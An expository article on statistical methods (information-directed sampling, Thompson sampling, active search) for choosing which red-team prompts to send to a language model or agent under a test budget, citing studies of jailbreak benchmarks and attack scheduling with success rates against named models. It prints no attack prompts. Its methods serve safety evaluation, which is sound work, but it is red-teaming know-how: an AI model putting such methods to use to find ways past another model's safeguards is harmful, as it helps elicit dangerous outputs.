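# Information-directed sampling for choosing red-team prompts when the tested model changes

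## Red-teaming as a sequence of choices under a budget

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The US standards institute NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces the idea to adversarial exercises in defence and computer security, and reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made it a standard part of evaluation. To test a language model, or an agent built on one, a tester sends it a prompt and checks whether it gives a response that it should not, such as working instructions for fraud.

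Tests take time and money, so a tester can rarely run every prompt worth trying and has to decide after each result which prompt to send next. Information-directed sampling (IDS) is a rule for making that decision. Russo and Van Roy (2017) developed it in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* for bandit problems, in which a learner tries to find out which of several options gives the most reward while already collecting rewards. IDS weighs the reward a choice is likely to forgo against the information it would provide.

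### The pool, the judge and the failure probability

The tester starts with a pool of candidate prompts, which may come from people or from another model. The pool can be much larger than the budget. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbot BlenderBot-3B with a limit of 20,000 queries, and their largest pool held a million prompts.

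A judge labels each response as a failure (1) or not (0). The judge can be a person, a text-matching program or another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of responses that the judge flags as the share of true failures times the judge's hit rate, plus the share of harmless responses times its false-alarm rate. If a prompt truly fails 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of harmless responses, it will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of responses, and about two thirds of those flags will be false. A tester who sees only the labels will therefore estimate a failure rate of about 14% instead of 5%.

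The same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. A language model picks each word fragment of its response at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely fragment. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received different labels on different runs. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely fragment, 5–12% still did. Some of this remaining variation comes from the judge that labels the responses, and some from the hardware. Servers process requests in batches, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes changed responses to the make-up of the batch, which alters the order in which numbers are added and can change which of two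 nearly tied fragments is picked. In that paper's runs, 1.0–4.3% of verdicts flipped. Larsen also found that instability varied widely by topic, with 89% of copyright-related prompts unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm.

One test therefore gives one random outcome, but the tester wants to know the failure probability, which is the chance that a response to a given prompt from a given version of the tested model is a failure. (A version is one fixed state of the model; any update or retraining creates a new one.) Even small failure probabilities matter if users can retry. At probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K runs is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a prompt with p = 0.01 will fail at least once in 392 runs with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts produced at least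 one response that the judge flagged.

### Three prompts and ten tests

Suppose the pool holds only prompts A, B and C, and the budget is ten tests. This is a small bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several levers with unknown payout rates and can learn those rates only by pulling the levers. Here each prompt is a lever, each test is a pull and each failure is a payout.

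Before testing, the tester might treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior is the tester's probability distribution over the unknown quantities, given the results so far. From this starting point updating is a matter of counting, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain. After f failures and s passes, the posterior for a prompt is a Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with mean (1 + f)/(2 + f + s). Halfway through the budget, the record might look like this:

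| Prompt | Tests | Failures | Posterior | Mean | Chance that it is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.56 |
| B | 2 | 0 | Beta(1, 3) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.38 |

"Best" here means having the highest failure probability, and the last column follows from the three curves.

Regret is the number of failures that the best possible choices would have found, minus the number actually found. Suppose the true failure probabilities, which the tester cannot see, are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C. Five tests of C would have found 5 × 0.8 = 4 failures on average. Three tests of A and two of B find 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2 on average, so the expected regret is 1.8 failures. Repeated failures on the same prompt each count in full here. If each prompt can count only once, as in *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery*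 (2022), regret is measured against the best set of distinct prompts.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a list of possibilities, it is the sum of p × log2(1/p), where p is the probability of each possibility. Before the first test, the three prompts were equally likely to be the best, so the entropy was log2 3 = 1.58 bits. The last column of the table gives 0.47 + 0.25 + 0.53 = 1.25 bits, so five tests have removed about a third of a bit.

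The mutual information between an unknown and a test result, also called information gain in this setting, is the expected fall in the unknown's entropy from seeing the result. A test of C is as likely to fail as to pass. A failure would leave 1.16 bits of uncertainty about which prompt is best, and a pass would leave 1.08, so the information gain is 1.25 − (0.5 × 1.16 + 0.5 × 1.08) = 0.13 bits. A fourth test of A would gain only 0.03 bits.

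### Greedy, upper-confidence-bound and Thompson selection

Greedy selection always tests the prompt with the best current estimate. In the example, the tester would start with A and move to C only if A's mean fell below 0.50. A's true failure probability is 0.6, so about three times in four the tester will use all five remaining tests on A and never learn that C fails more often. Russo and colleagues describe the same problem with three levers whose payout rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst lever pays on its first two pulls, a greedy player keeps pulling it, because the estimates for the untried levers stay at 0.5.

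Upper-confidence-bound selection adds a bonus that is larger for prompts with fewer tests. In the version called UCB1, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out, the tester runs every prompt once and then always picks the prompt with the highest sum of average result and "confidence radius", a margin that shrinks as that prompt is tested more. A prompt can rank first because the model often fails on it or because the tester has hardly tried it. Here the tester would run C next. With a budget this small, however, the tester does little more than take turns among the prompts, because the radius is so large. A standard radius is √(2 ln T / n), for a budget of T tests and n tests of the prompt. Even for A, the most tested prompt, the radius is 1.24, which is larger than any probability can be.

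Thompson sampling draws one set of failure probabilities from the posterior and tests the prompt with the highest one. It therefore picks each prompt with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the prompt is the best. In the example, the tester would pick A with probability 0.56, C with 0.38 and B with 0.06.

All of these are shortcuts. An optimal plan exists, and for three prompts and ten tests a computer can find it by working backwards through the 5,005 possible tallies with at least one test left. Russo and Van Roy note that computing, or even storing, such a plan is generally infeasible for larger problems.

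### Finding failures and learning to predict them

A tester wants to find failures now, to report and fix them, and also wants a failure predictor to guide later tests. The failure predictor is a statistical model, fitted to the results so far, that estimates failure probabilities for untested prompts. It relies on a response model, which is an assumption about how the failure probabilities of different prompts are related. In the three-prompt example they are unrelated, so testing A gives no information about how often C fails. With a million prompts and 20,000 tests, a tester who assumes no relation learns nothing about at least 98% of the pool.

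The prompt most likely to produce a failure can teach the tester little. Suppose the model has failed on prompt D in 90 of 100 tests. The pool also holds many untested prompts of two kinds, requests written in an encoded alphabet and requests framed as fiction. The tester believes the model is weak against exactly one kind and considers each equally likely. The model fails 80% of the time on prompts of the kind it is weak against and 10% of the time on the other kind.

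D is the obvious choice for getting a failure now, because it fails with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for an encoded prompt. But D fails equally often whichever kind is weak, so testing it again gives no information about which kind that is. Testing a single encoded prompt gives 0.40 bits of information, out of 1 bit of uncertainty. If it fails, the next encoded prompt has a failure probability of 0.72. If it passes, the tester switches to fiction, which has a failure probability of 0.67. Either way, the tester gives up about half a failure on one test and raises the expected yield of every later test of an untested prompt from 0.45 to about 0.7. This is well worth doing with fifty untested prompts still to run, but not with only one test left in the budget.

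Russo and Van Roy give an extreme example of the same idea. One of K options pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, while an extra option pays a smaller sum whose exact size identifies the winner. Upper-confidence-bound and Thompson selection never choose the extra option, because it cannot be the best, so they rule out candidates one at a time. IDS chooses it first. The savings in red-teaming are smaller, since a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. Identifying one weak spot among 1,000 equally likely ones with certainty could take as few as ten tests.

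### When developers update the tested model

The calculations above assume that each failure probability stays constant. That assumption breaks if developers retrain the model or add a filter between tests. Prompt D's 90 failures then come from an earlier version, and if the developers fixed the weakness it exposed, D may now rarely cause a failure. The best prompt can also change, which changes the baseline for measuring regret.

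An update also changes which information is worth having. Established bandit methods mainly reduce uncertainty about which option is currently best. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026) point out in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* that this can be insufficient when a different option will be best later. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. Rankings of attacks by past success gave testers a strong start but became less reliable once a new defence was placed in front of the model, and fresh results were particularly valuable then.

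The judge's error rates can also differ between versions of the tested model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags 60% of responses from one and 46% from the other. A tester who saw those figures before and after an update would probably wrongly report an improvement.

### The evidence so far

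Nobody appears to have published a trial of IDS in language-model red-teaming. Russo and Van Roy proved bounds on its expected regret for a broad class of problems, and in their simulations of standard bandits it outperformed upper-confidence-bound and Thompson selection. IDS has also been used in other fields. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) includes a worked example that compares several criteria, each used to make one choice. Choosing for the lowest immediate regret gave a mean regret of 0.54 at that step and 0.66 at the next. IDS gave 0.65 and then 0.11, so its regret was slightly higher at first and much lower afterwards. Choosing for information alone gave 1.19 and then 0.09. A criterion that looked one step ahead had even lower regret at the later step, 0.04.

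The evidence from language models concerns rules related to information-directed sampling. Lee and colleagues used past results to choose each new batch of prompts, and in one setting found more than three times as many failures as the baseline methods. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treated each prompt as a lever with its own Beta posterior, much as in the example above, but chose tests to estimate a benchmark score precisely instead of to find failures. On two agent benchmarks, greedy selection needed 43–44% fewer responses than testing the prompts in turn, and did slightly better than Thompson sampling. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, neither method helped when the score was the number of prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike. When that threshold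 was 80% or lower, greedy selection saved 54–84% of the budget on the same prompts and the same model.

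## Finding failures now and what counts as a find

A gambler who finds a lever that pays out 80% of the time does well to keep pulling it, because every payout is worth the same. A red-teamer gains much less from repeating a prompt that has already produced a failure, because another failure mostly confirms what they already knew. Which prompts are worth testing therefore depends on how the tester counts finds.

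Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one experiment and 150 times each in a later one. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first and 7.54% in the second, so the longer experiment would have added almost nothing for a tester who wanted an overall failure rate. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Some of the extra prompts may be false alarms, since one flagged response in 150 is enough to count a prompt. When one author checked 200 responses by hand, 81% of the judge's flags were correct.

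### Choosing each prompt once

*Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* formalizes the version of the task in which repeats don't count. The tester has a pool of n prompts and can run T tests, with T much smaller than n. At each step the tester picks a prompt, sees its label and removes it from the pool. The aim is to maximize the sum of the labels, which here means finding as many failing prompts as possible.

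Write f(x) for the failure probability of prompt x, and X_1, …, X_T for the prompts that the tester chose. The regret is

R_T = max [f(x_1) + … + f(x_T)] − [f(X_1) + … + f(X_T)],

where the maximum runs over all sets of T different prompts in the pool. The paper studies the average of this quantity over the tester's prior beliefs and over the randomness in labels and choices. Take the earlier example, with failure probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C, and a budget of two tests. The best pair is C and A, with 1.4 expected failures. A tester who chooses A and B can expect 0.8, so the regret is 0.6. In a standard bandit the comparison would be with two tests of C, which yield 1.6, and the regret would be 0.8.

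The formulation fits language models imperfectly, because it removes a prompt after a pass as well as after a failure. A prompt that fails one time in five will usually pass its only test and be removed. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, 4,923 prompts passed all five early runs, and 790 of these failed at least once in the 150 later runs. A tester could instead keep each prompt in the pool until it fails, but the paper's proofs do not cover that variant.

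Proposition 1 of the paper concerns a budget of T tests and a pool of n = T² prompts with no known relation between them. For any selection rule, there is some prior under which expected regret grows at least in proportion to T, so the average loss per test does not approach zero as the budget grows.

The proof divides the pool into T groups of T prompts and compares two possible worlds. In the first, prompts in group 1 have an average label of 1/2 and all others have 0. The tester has only T tests, so at least one other group receives no more than about one test on average. The second world is the same except that this neglected group has an average label of 1. The labels are noisy, so the tester cannot reliably tell the worlds apart from one or two tests of that group. A rule that uses more than half its tests on group 1 loses heavily in the second world, and a rule that uses fewer loses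 heavily in the first.

As a simpler example, suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 that always fail, the rest never fail, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Each test has a 1% chance of finding a failing prompt, whatever rule the tester follows. A hundred tests find one failing prompt on average, while the best hundred choices would have found 100, so the regret is 99. For this to happen, the pool only needs to be much larger than the budget, as it was for Lee and colleagues. It does not need to be as large as T².

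No selection rule, including IDS, can beat random testing in such a pool. A rule can gain an advantage only by using relations between prompts, and the paper proves bounds for linear, low-rank and graph-shaped relations.

Real prompts do appear to be related. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a failure predictor on the five early runs and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had passed all of them. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% of prompts failed at least once in the 150 later runs, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. Testing only that tenth would have found 2.54 times as many hidden failures as testing a random tenth. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, would have found 2.40 times as many. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the predictor would have found 1.87 times as many as random testing.

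### Active search and the remaining budget

*Active search* is the task of finding as many members of a class as possible with a fixed number of yes-or-no tests. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) derived the optimal policy in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. At each step, the tester chooses the test that leads to the highest expected number of finds by the end of the budget, assuming optimal choices afterwards. With one test left, this policy is the same as greedy selection.

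Greedy selection can be wrong even with only two tests left. Suppose two prompts use the same trick, and the tester believes that the model either fails on both or passes on both, with a 40% chance of failure. A third, unrelated prompt has a 50% chance. Greedy selection tests the unrelated prompt and then one of the pair, for 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 expected finds. Starting with the pair is better. If the model fails on the first prompt, the tester uses the other for a certain second find, and if it passes, the tester switches to the unrelated prompt. This gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 expected finds. In general, if the pair has failure probability ε and the single prompt has a higher probability δ, starting with the pair gains ε(1 − δ), which is positive whenever δ is below 1.

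Garnett and colleagues proved that, for any two planning horizons and any factor, there is a pool in which the longer horizon finds more targets by at least that factor. Their construction uses groups of prompts that all share one label. For example, a tester might have a budget of 1,000 tests and a pool with 1,000 single prompts, each with a 1% chance of failing, and 1,000 groups of 1,000 prompts, each group with a 0.9% chance that all its prompts fail. Greedy selection picks the single prompts because they are more likely to fail, and finds ten failures on average. A tester who plans two steps ahead takes into account that after one failure in a group, the next test in that group is certain to find another, and so tries one prompt from each group until one fails. This takes about 111 tests, and the tester can use the rest of the budget on the failing group, for a total of about 890 finds.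 If groups of ℓ prompts replace the single prompts, the same construction can mislead a tester who plans ℓ steps ahead.

That pool is artificial, and planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation over ℓ steps and n prompts takes about (2n)^ℓ operations, or 8 × 10^18 for three steps and a million prompts. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) reported a proof that no policy with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal result in every pool.

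They proposed an approximation called efficient nonmyopic search (ENS). ENS scores each candidate prompt by adding the chance that testing it finds a target to the number of finds expected from the remaining tests. To make that number easy to compute, ENS assumes the tester will run all the remaining tests at once, on the prompts that look best after the candidate's result.

The earlier example of encoded and fictional prompts shows how the remaining budget affects which prompt ENS picks. The first encoded prompt fails with probability 0.45, and later prompts, drawn from whichever kind then looks better, fail with probability 0.695 on average. Suppose the pool also holds many unrelated prompts that each fail with probability 0.6. With k tests left, an encoded prompt scores 0.45 + 0.695(k − 1) and an unrelated one scores 0.6k. With two tests left, the scores are 1.145 and 1.2, so ENS picks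 the unrelated prompt. With three left, they are 1.84 and 1.8, so ENS picks the encoded prompt. With ten left, they are about 6.7 and 6.0. Exploring is worth less as the budget runs out, and ENS accounts for this without an exploration setting for the tester to tune.

In practice the gains are modest. Jiang and colleagues simulated a search for active drug compounds with 500 tests. Greedy selection found 289 compounds on average, two-step planning 297 and ENS 303. With a different chemical description of the same compounds, the figures were 255, 261 and 276. In a search for alloys that form metallic glass, ENS was given 900 tests. After the first 100, it had found 89.0 alloys, slightly fewer than greedy selection's 90.8, but by the end it had found 815 to greedy selection's 798. When ENS was given only 100 tests, it explored less and found 94.5.

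Red-teamers often send prompts in batches, so they choose each prompt with fewer earlier results to go on. In ten of the drug searches, greedy selection found 270 compounds when it chose one at a time and 208 when it chose 100 at a time. The drop was smaller for ENS, from 295 compounds to 264 with its batch version.

Planning ahead also depends on a good failure predictor, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it may do harm if the predictor is wrong. In simulations with a linear response model, *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* found that ENS did worse than IDS when labels had little noise and better when they had a lot. The authors suspect that ENS explores too much because it overestimates how useful each new label will be late in the search. Labels from language models are noisy, so these simulations don't give a clear reason to prefer IDS for red-teaming.

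### Credit for different kinds of failure

A tester who counts each prompt once can still count fifty rewordings of one successful request separately, though they may all expose the same weakness. Training an attacker model only on success can also reduce the variety of its attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded a model only when its attacks succeeded. Over three training runs, its success rate rose, but its attacks kept only 61–63% of their original variety, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of their text.

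Lee and colleagues made diversity part of their goal and measured it with Self-BLEU, a score for how much the wording of a set of texts overlaps. The score detects close rewordings, but two prompts with no words in common can still exploit the same weakness.

Another approach is to sort failures into kinds and give less credit for each further find of the same kind. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2023) values m finds of one kind at log(1 + m) and adds up the values across kinds. With natural logarithms, ten failures of one kind are worth 2.4 in total, five in each of two kinds are worth 3.6, and one in each of ten kinds is worth 6.9.

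This changes even the choice of the last test, where plain active search picks the prompt most likely to fail. Suppose the tester already has nine failures of one kind. Another prompt of that kind with a 90% chance of failing adds 0.9 × log(11/10) = 0.09 in expectation. A prompt of a new kind with a 20% chance adds 0.2 × log 2 = 0.14, so it is the better choice.

Seeking variety can mean finding far fewer targets. In a drug search with nine kinds of target and 500 tests, ENS found 415 targets and scored 13.8 on the logarithmic scale, while Nguyen and Garnett's method found 269 and scored 23.4. Their method's score is what an even spread of about 12 finds in each kind would give, while the ENS score matches an even spread of fewer than 4. On a set of research papers, where targets were more common, the loss was much smaller, with 434 finds instead of 459. The method requires a list of kinds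 before the search starts. A red-teamer can list the types of harm to look for, but usually not the weaknesses that cause them.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one input that the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern with a common cause. Its example scoring rule gives each mode credit for its failures up to a cap. With a cap of five, thirty failures of one mode score 5, while three failures in each of ten modes score 30. The system divides its tests between new topics and close variations on earlier questions, rather than optimizing this score directly. After the tests, a clustering program groups the failures by both the question and the type of error.

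For DeepSeek-v3.2, this produced 10 groups averaging 11 failures each, compared with 4 groups of about 30 from existing benchmarks. The clustering program sets aside failures that fit no group, with reported noise rates of 32% to 51%. Answers to all the questions could be marked right or wrong, which makes failures easier to check than in most red-teaming for harmful content.

### The airline-agent replay study

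Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, weighted failures by their consequences. They tested an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios, 50 from the benchmark τ-bench and 20 of their own, in which a simulated customer asks for things such as bookings, changes and cancellations. Each scenario had a fixed impact score: 5 for irreversible actions, 4 for changes that involve a payment or need confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for requests for information. Each time the agent failed a scenario, the selection rule earned that scenario's impact score.

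The authors recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario, and compared selection rules by replaying them. For each of 30 replays, they shuffled the trials within each scenario. When a rule picked a scenario, it received that scenario's next recorded result, so the results for each scenario came in the same order for every rule. They then compared each rule with an "oracle" that knew every outcome in advance and picked the most valuable failures. After 50 trials, the oracle scored 250 by finding 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. No real tester could match this, since even a tester who knew every failure probability could not predict individual outcomes.

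The table gives each rule's score as a percentage of the oracle's:

| Selection rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every scenario in turn | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Risk heuristic: failure rate × impact | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling × impact | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
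| Contextual Thompson sampling × impact | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

Plain Thompson sampling treats the scenarios as unrelated and multiplies each failure probability it draws by the impact score. The contextual version adds a failure predictor that uses features known before testing, such as whether the task involves a payment. Its prediction counts as much as two extra trials of the scenario, so it matters most when the scenario has few trials.

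At 50 trials, most of the advantage over uniform testing comes from following observed failures and weighting them by impact. The first raises the score from 24.9% to 66.5%, and the second raises it to 82.1%. Plain Thompson sampling does not improve on this simple heuristic. The contextual version adds four percentage points because it can predict results for scenarios with few or no trials. At 100 trials, the heuristic scores slightly higher than both Thompson rules, although its lead over the contextual version is not statistically significant.

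How a rule explores makes a clearer difference at 300 trials, where both Thompson rules are about eight points ahead of the heuristic. The heuristic picks a scenario at random 10% of the time, and it assumes that an untested scenario will fail until a trial shows otherwise. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute the gap to this fixed 10% rate of random testing, whereas Thompson sampling explores less as its posteriors sharpen. The study did not include a rule that never explores, so the eight-point gap is only a comparison between ways of exploring.

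The scoring also favours rules that return to the same scenarios. The reported costs imply that contextual Thompson sampling found about 44 failures in its 50 trials and uniform testing about 22. Uniform testing runs every scenario once before repeating any, so its 22 failures all came from different scenarios. Thompson sampling's 44 could have come from only a handful of scenarios, since each has up to 17 recorded trials. If each scenario counted once, Thompson sampling's advantage would shrink and might disappear. The authors caution that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

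The agent and the simulated customer both ran on GPT-4o, which was several generations old by late 2026. The agent failed in about 42% of trials. A newer agent would probably fail less often, which would leave all of these adaptive rules with fewer early failures to learn from.

Adaptive selection does not always show a benefit. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an adaptive way of building test prompts to uniform sampling with the same query budget and did not find the adaptive method better.

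*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested newer models and counted each harmful request once, stopping as soon as one of 30 known attacks succeeded. Trying the attacks in a fixed order based on past success, without exploration, succeeded within five attempts on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so exploration could add almost nothing. The same approach succeeded on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2, where a better choice of attacks could help more.

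## Learning where failures lie and what information gain measures

Before choosing tests for what they teach, the tester has to decide what to learn about. In the example of encoded and fictional prompts, the unknown was which kind of prompt the tested model is weak against. For a different unknown, a different test may be the most informative. If U is the unknown and Y_x is the label from a test of prompt x, the information gain is

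I(U; Y_x) = H(U) − H(U | Y_x),

where H(U) is the current entropy of U and H(U | Y_x) is what the tester expects to remain of it after seeing the label.

### Four possible targets

Russo and Van Roy use I(A*; Y_x), where A* is the worst prompt, the one with the highest failure probability. This suits a bandit problem in which the same action can be rewarded repeatedly. If each prompt counts only once, a tester with k tests left needs to know the k worst remaining prompts. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* therefore uses I(X*_1, …, X*_k; Y_x), where X*_i is the i-th worst remaining prompt. The list gets shorter by one after each test.

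A tester could also try to learn θ, all the parameters that the failure predictor has to estimate. The gain is then I(θ; Y_x). When the response model includes no relation between prompts, θ is the list of all their failure probabilities. Or the tester may only need a summary for a report, such as W, the number of prompts whose failure probability is above a risk threshold ν. The gain is then I(W; Y_x).

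These targets can lead to four different choices. Suppose the tester has three tests left and a pool of six unrelated prompts. The tester already knows that the model fails on E 90% of the time and on F 70% of the time. Each of the other four prompts has two possible failure probabilities, which the tester considers equally likely. The table gives the information from one test, in bits:

| Prompt | Possible failure probabilities | About the worst prompt | About the three worst, in order | About all failure probabilities | About the number above 10% |
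|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| H | 0.50 or 0.80 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| J | 0.20 or 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| K | 0.05 or 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only G could turn out to be worse than E, so a tester who wants the worst prompt tests G. H is the best choice for learning the three worst, because it could replace F as the third worst. J has the widest gap between its two possible values, so testing it gives the most information about the failure probabilities as a whole. K is the only prompt that could be on either side of the 10% threshold.

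### Why information-directed sampling targets the best choice

A test of J gives about six times as much information as a test of G, but none of it helps the tester find failures in the next three tests, because J always fails less often than F. Russo and Van Roy chose the best action as their target to avoid rewarding irrelevant information like this. They give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks a favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 if that is the customer's first choice overall, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn anything. But if the shop follows a rule that also rewards information about all the customer's preferences, it will show everything once, then hide the first choice to find out the second, then hide both to find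 out the third. If the reward is large enough, the shop will continue like this for many rounds.

The mathematical relation between the two targets comes from the data-processing inequality. If one quantity is computed from another, an observation cannot give more information about the computed quantity than about the original. The worst prompt is computed from the failure probabilities, so

I(A*; Y_x) ≤ I(θ; Y_x).

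The same is true of the other two targets, so in each row of the table, no entry is larger than the one for all failure probabilities.

Russo and Van Roy also analysed a variant of IDS that uses θ as its target, which can be easier to compute. IDS minimizes the squared expected regret per bit of information. A test provides at least as much information about θ as about A*, so this ratio is no higher for the variant, and their bounds on it carry over. If the ratio never exceeds λ, the variant's expected regret over T tests is at most √(λ H(θ) T), provided θ has finitely many possible values. The bound for ordinary IDS has H(A*) in place of H(θ).

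H(θ) can be much larger than H(A*). With 1,000 unrelated prompts, each with two equally likely failure probabilities, H(θ) is 1,000 bits, while H(A*) is at most log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. For the same λ, the bound for the variant is at least ten times as high. A failure predictor with only a few parameters would narrow this gap.

The tester can also choose how to measure uncertainty. A different measure, Tsallis entropy, gives IDS a regret bound that grows more slowly with the number of options. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, simulated problems with up to 100 unrelated options and found no difference between the two versions beyond statistical error. They suggest that the bounds differ because the proofs assume the worst ratio at every step, whereas the ratio fell over time in the simulations. At least for unrelated prompts, the choice of entropy seems to matter much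 less than the choice of target.

A tester who wants to reuse the failure predictor has a reason to learn about J, even though regret counts only missed failures and gives no value to knowledge that remains after the last test. With one test left, E would produce 0.9 failures on average and J would produce 0.4. Testing J instead of E therefore finds 0.5 fewer failures on average, but gives 0.12 bits of information about J's failure probability. That may be worthwhile if the predictor will later help to design a filter or choose tests for another version, although a model update may change which parameters are worth knowing. The tester has to decide how many missed failures a bit is worth, because the definition of regret doesn't specify this. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* notes that finding good options and improving the predictor call for similar choices early on, when predictions are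 unreliable, and for different ones later.

Ignoring regret during the search does not solve this problem by itself. Russo and Van Roy show that always choosing the test with the most information about A* leads to a final choice with an expected shortfall of at most √(λ H(A*) / T). But this guarantee covers only that choice, not the accuracy of predictions for the rest of the pool.

### How little one test can reveal

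Whatever the target, a label cannot give more information than its own entropy. This follows because the information gain can also be written as H(Y_x) − H(Y_x | U). If the tester believes that a prompt will fail with probability 0.01, the limit is

0.01 × log2(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log2(1/0.99) = 0.081 bits.

At that rate, one bit takes at least 12 tests. In practice it usually takes far more, because a test reaches the limit only if the unknown fully determines the label, as it would if the model had a 1% chance of always failing on the prompt and a 99% chance of never failing on it. If the failure probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the overall chance of failure is still 1%, but a test gives only 0.010 bits about which of the two values is correct. A label that is hard to predict may also carry no information. A prompt known to fail exactly half the time has a label entropy of 1 bit,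 but the tester learns nothing by testing it again.

Judge errors lower the limit further. If the judge mislabels one result in five, at random and at the same rate for failures and passes, someone who knew the true result would still have 0.2 × log2(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log2(1/0.8) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it can give at most 0.28 bits about anything else. With this judge, testing an encoded prompt in the earlier example would give 0.13 bits instead of 0.40.

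Rare failures are even harder to learn about when the judge makes errors. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, this judge will flag 20.6% of the responses, compared with 20% if the prompt never caused one. The most a tester can learn from one test falls from 0.081 bits with a perfect judge to 0.012 bits with this one. A tester looking for rare failures will therefore often learn more from other prompts that exploit the same weakness and cause failures more often, as long as the response model links the prompts correctly.

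Labelling the same response again helps only if the judge's errors vary from one reading to the next. If a judge always mistakes a certain kind of harmless response for a failure, its labels are consistent, and more tests will only concentrate the posterior on the wrong answer. Kher and colleagues make the related point that when a judge labels at random, its errors become part of the estimated probability. The estimate then describes the model and the judge together.

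### Estimating how many prompts are risky

Kher and colleagues chose a summary as their target, the number of prompts whose pass rate is above a threshold ν. A pass means the model behaved as desired, for example by refusing a harmful request. The remaining prompts are the risky ones, so knowing this count also gives the number of risky prompts. The method measures uncertainty about the count by its variance instead of its entropy.

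Let γ be the posterior probability that a prompt's pass rate is at or below the threshold. The prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. One more test is expected to reduce this by

γ(1 − γ) − [p γ_1(1 − γ_1) + (1 − p) γ_0(1 − γ_0)],

where p is the estimated pass rate, γ_1 is the value of γ after another pass, and γ_0 is its value after another failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every pass rate was equally likely at the start. Testing a new prompt would reduce the variance by 0.063 on average. Testing a prompt that has failed three times out of three would reduce it by only 0.004, because that prompt is almost certainly below the threshold already. A tester looking for failures would choose the other way round, since the estimated failure probability is 0.8 for the prompt that keeps failing and 0.5 for the new one.

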